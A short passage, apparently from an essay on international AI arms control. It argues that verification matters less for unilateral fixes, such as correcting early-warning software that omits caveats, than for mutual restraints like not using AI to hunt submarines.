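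The lack of verification is a much bigger obstacle to some measures than to others. If a country agrees not to use AI to hunt submarines, it gives up a military advantage, so it needs to know whether its rival is cheating. But fixing warning software found to be omitting caveats benefits a country whatever its rivals do. The fix also benefits those rivals, because it makes a mistaken attack on them less likely.
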